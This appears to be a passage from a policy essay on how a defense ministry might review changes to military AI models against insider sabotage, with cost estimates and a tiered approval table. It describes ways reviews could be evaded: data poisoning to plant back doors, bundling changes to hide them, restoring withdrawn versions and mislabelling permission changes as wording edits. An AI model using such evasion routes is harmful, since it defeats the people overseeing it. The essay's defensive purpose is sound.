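The Defense Department's preference for speed is reasonable. A model with a known security hole stays exposed while its fix waits for approval, and soldiers may die because of a fault that an engineer repaired days ago. An enemy that updates its drones every week will gain an advantage over an army that takes a month. No military seems to have publicly reported a faction secretly altering one of its models, whereas ordinary software faults are common. One competent reviewer and a good set of automatic tests would catch many of those faults at much lower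 cost than paired review.

Burdensome rules can also make reviews worse. Engineers who face a long wait for every approval have a reason to bundle ten small changes into one large one, which is harder to check and makes a back door easier to hide. Reviewers who get too many trivial requests start approving them without reading them.

A rough calculation suggests that a ministry should worry less about reviewers' salaries than about delaying urgent or routine changes. A second reviewer who spends three hours on each change at $125 an hour costs $375 per change, or about $780,000 a year for 40 changes a week. If a captured model would do $10 billion of damage, that expense is worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of capture by at least one in 13,000. But if the extra half-day of delay costs another $10,000 per change, the yearly cost rises to nearly $22 million, and the reduction has to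 be about one in 460. Nobody knows the true probability of capture or the damage it would do.

So the answer to the argument for speed is to reserve the full process for fewer changes. The table shows one possible division.

| Change | Normal approval | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Whose orders the model follows, which weapons it controls, who may review, how the approval software works | Two reviewers under the full design | No exception |
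| Retraining, new weights or a waived test | Two reviewers under the full design | One outside reviewer, with a three-day limit |
| New wording in the instructions that leaves permissions alone | One outside reviewer, chosen by lottery | The duty reviewer from outside the army |
| Return to an earlier approved version | The engineer on duty, with an entry in the log | The same |

Retraining should rank near the top even when the amount of new data is small, since a few hundred malicious documents can be enough to plant a back door. The Grok incident is a reason to require an outside reviewer even for wording changes. Returning to an earlier version is usually safe, but a faction could use it to restore a flaw that others had removed, so the computers should block versions that reviewers have withdrawn.

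Three hours is plenty of time to review a corrected sentence, but far too little to search retrained weights for a back door. If the five most dangerous of the 40 weekly changes each got two reviewers for 12 hours apiece, and the other 35 each got one reviewer for three hours, the total would be 225 hours, slightly less than the original 240. Each reviewer of a dangerous change would have four times as long as before.

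The weak point is deciding which row a change belongs in. A faction would describe new permissions as a change of wording, much as a contractor might prefer to call a weapon semi-autonomous, so the engineer should not make that decision. Software can compare the old and new permissions and send any difference to two reviewers, and the single reviewer of a minor change should be able to escalate it. The outside office could also send a random tenth of minor changes through the full process. That would add about three or four full reviews a week, and a faction could never be certain that a change disguised as minor would go to only one reviewer.
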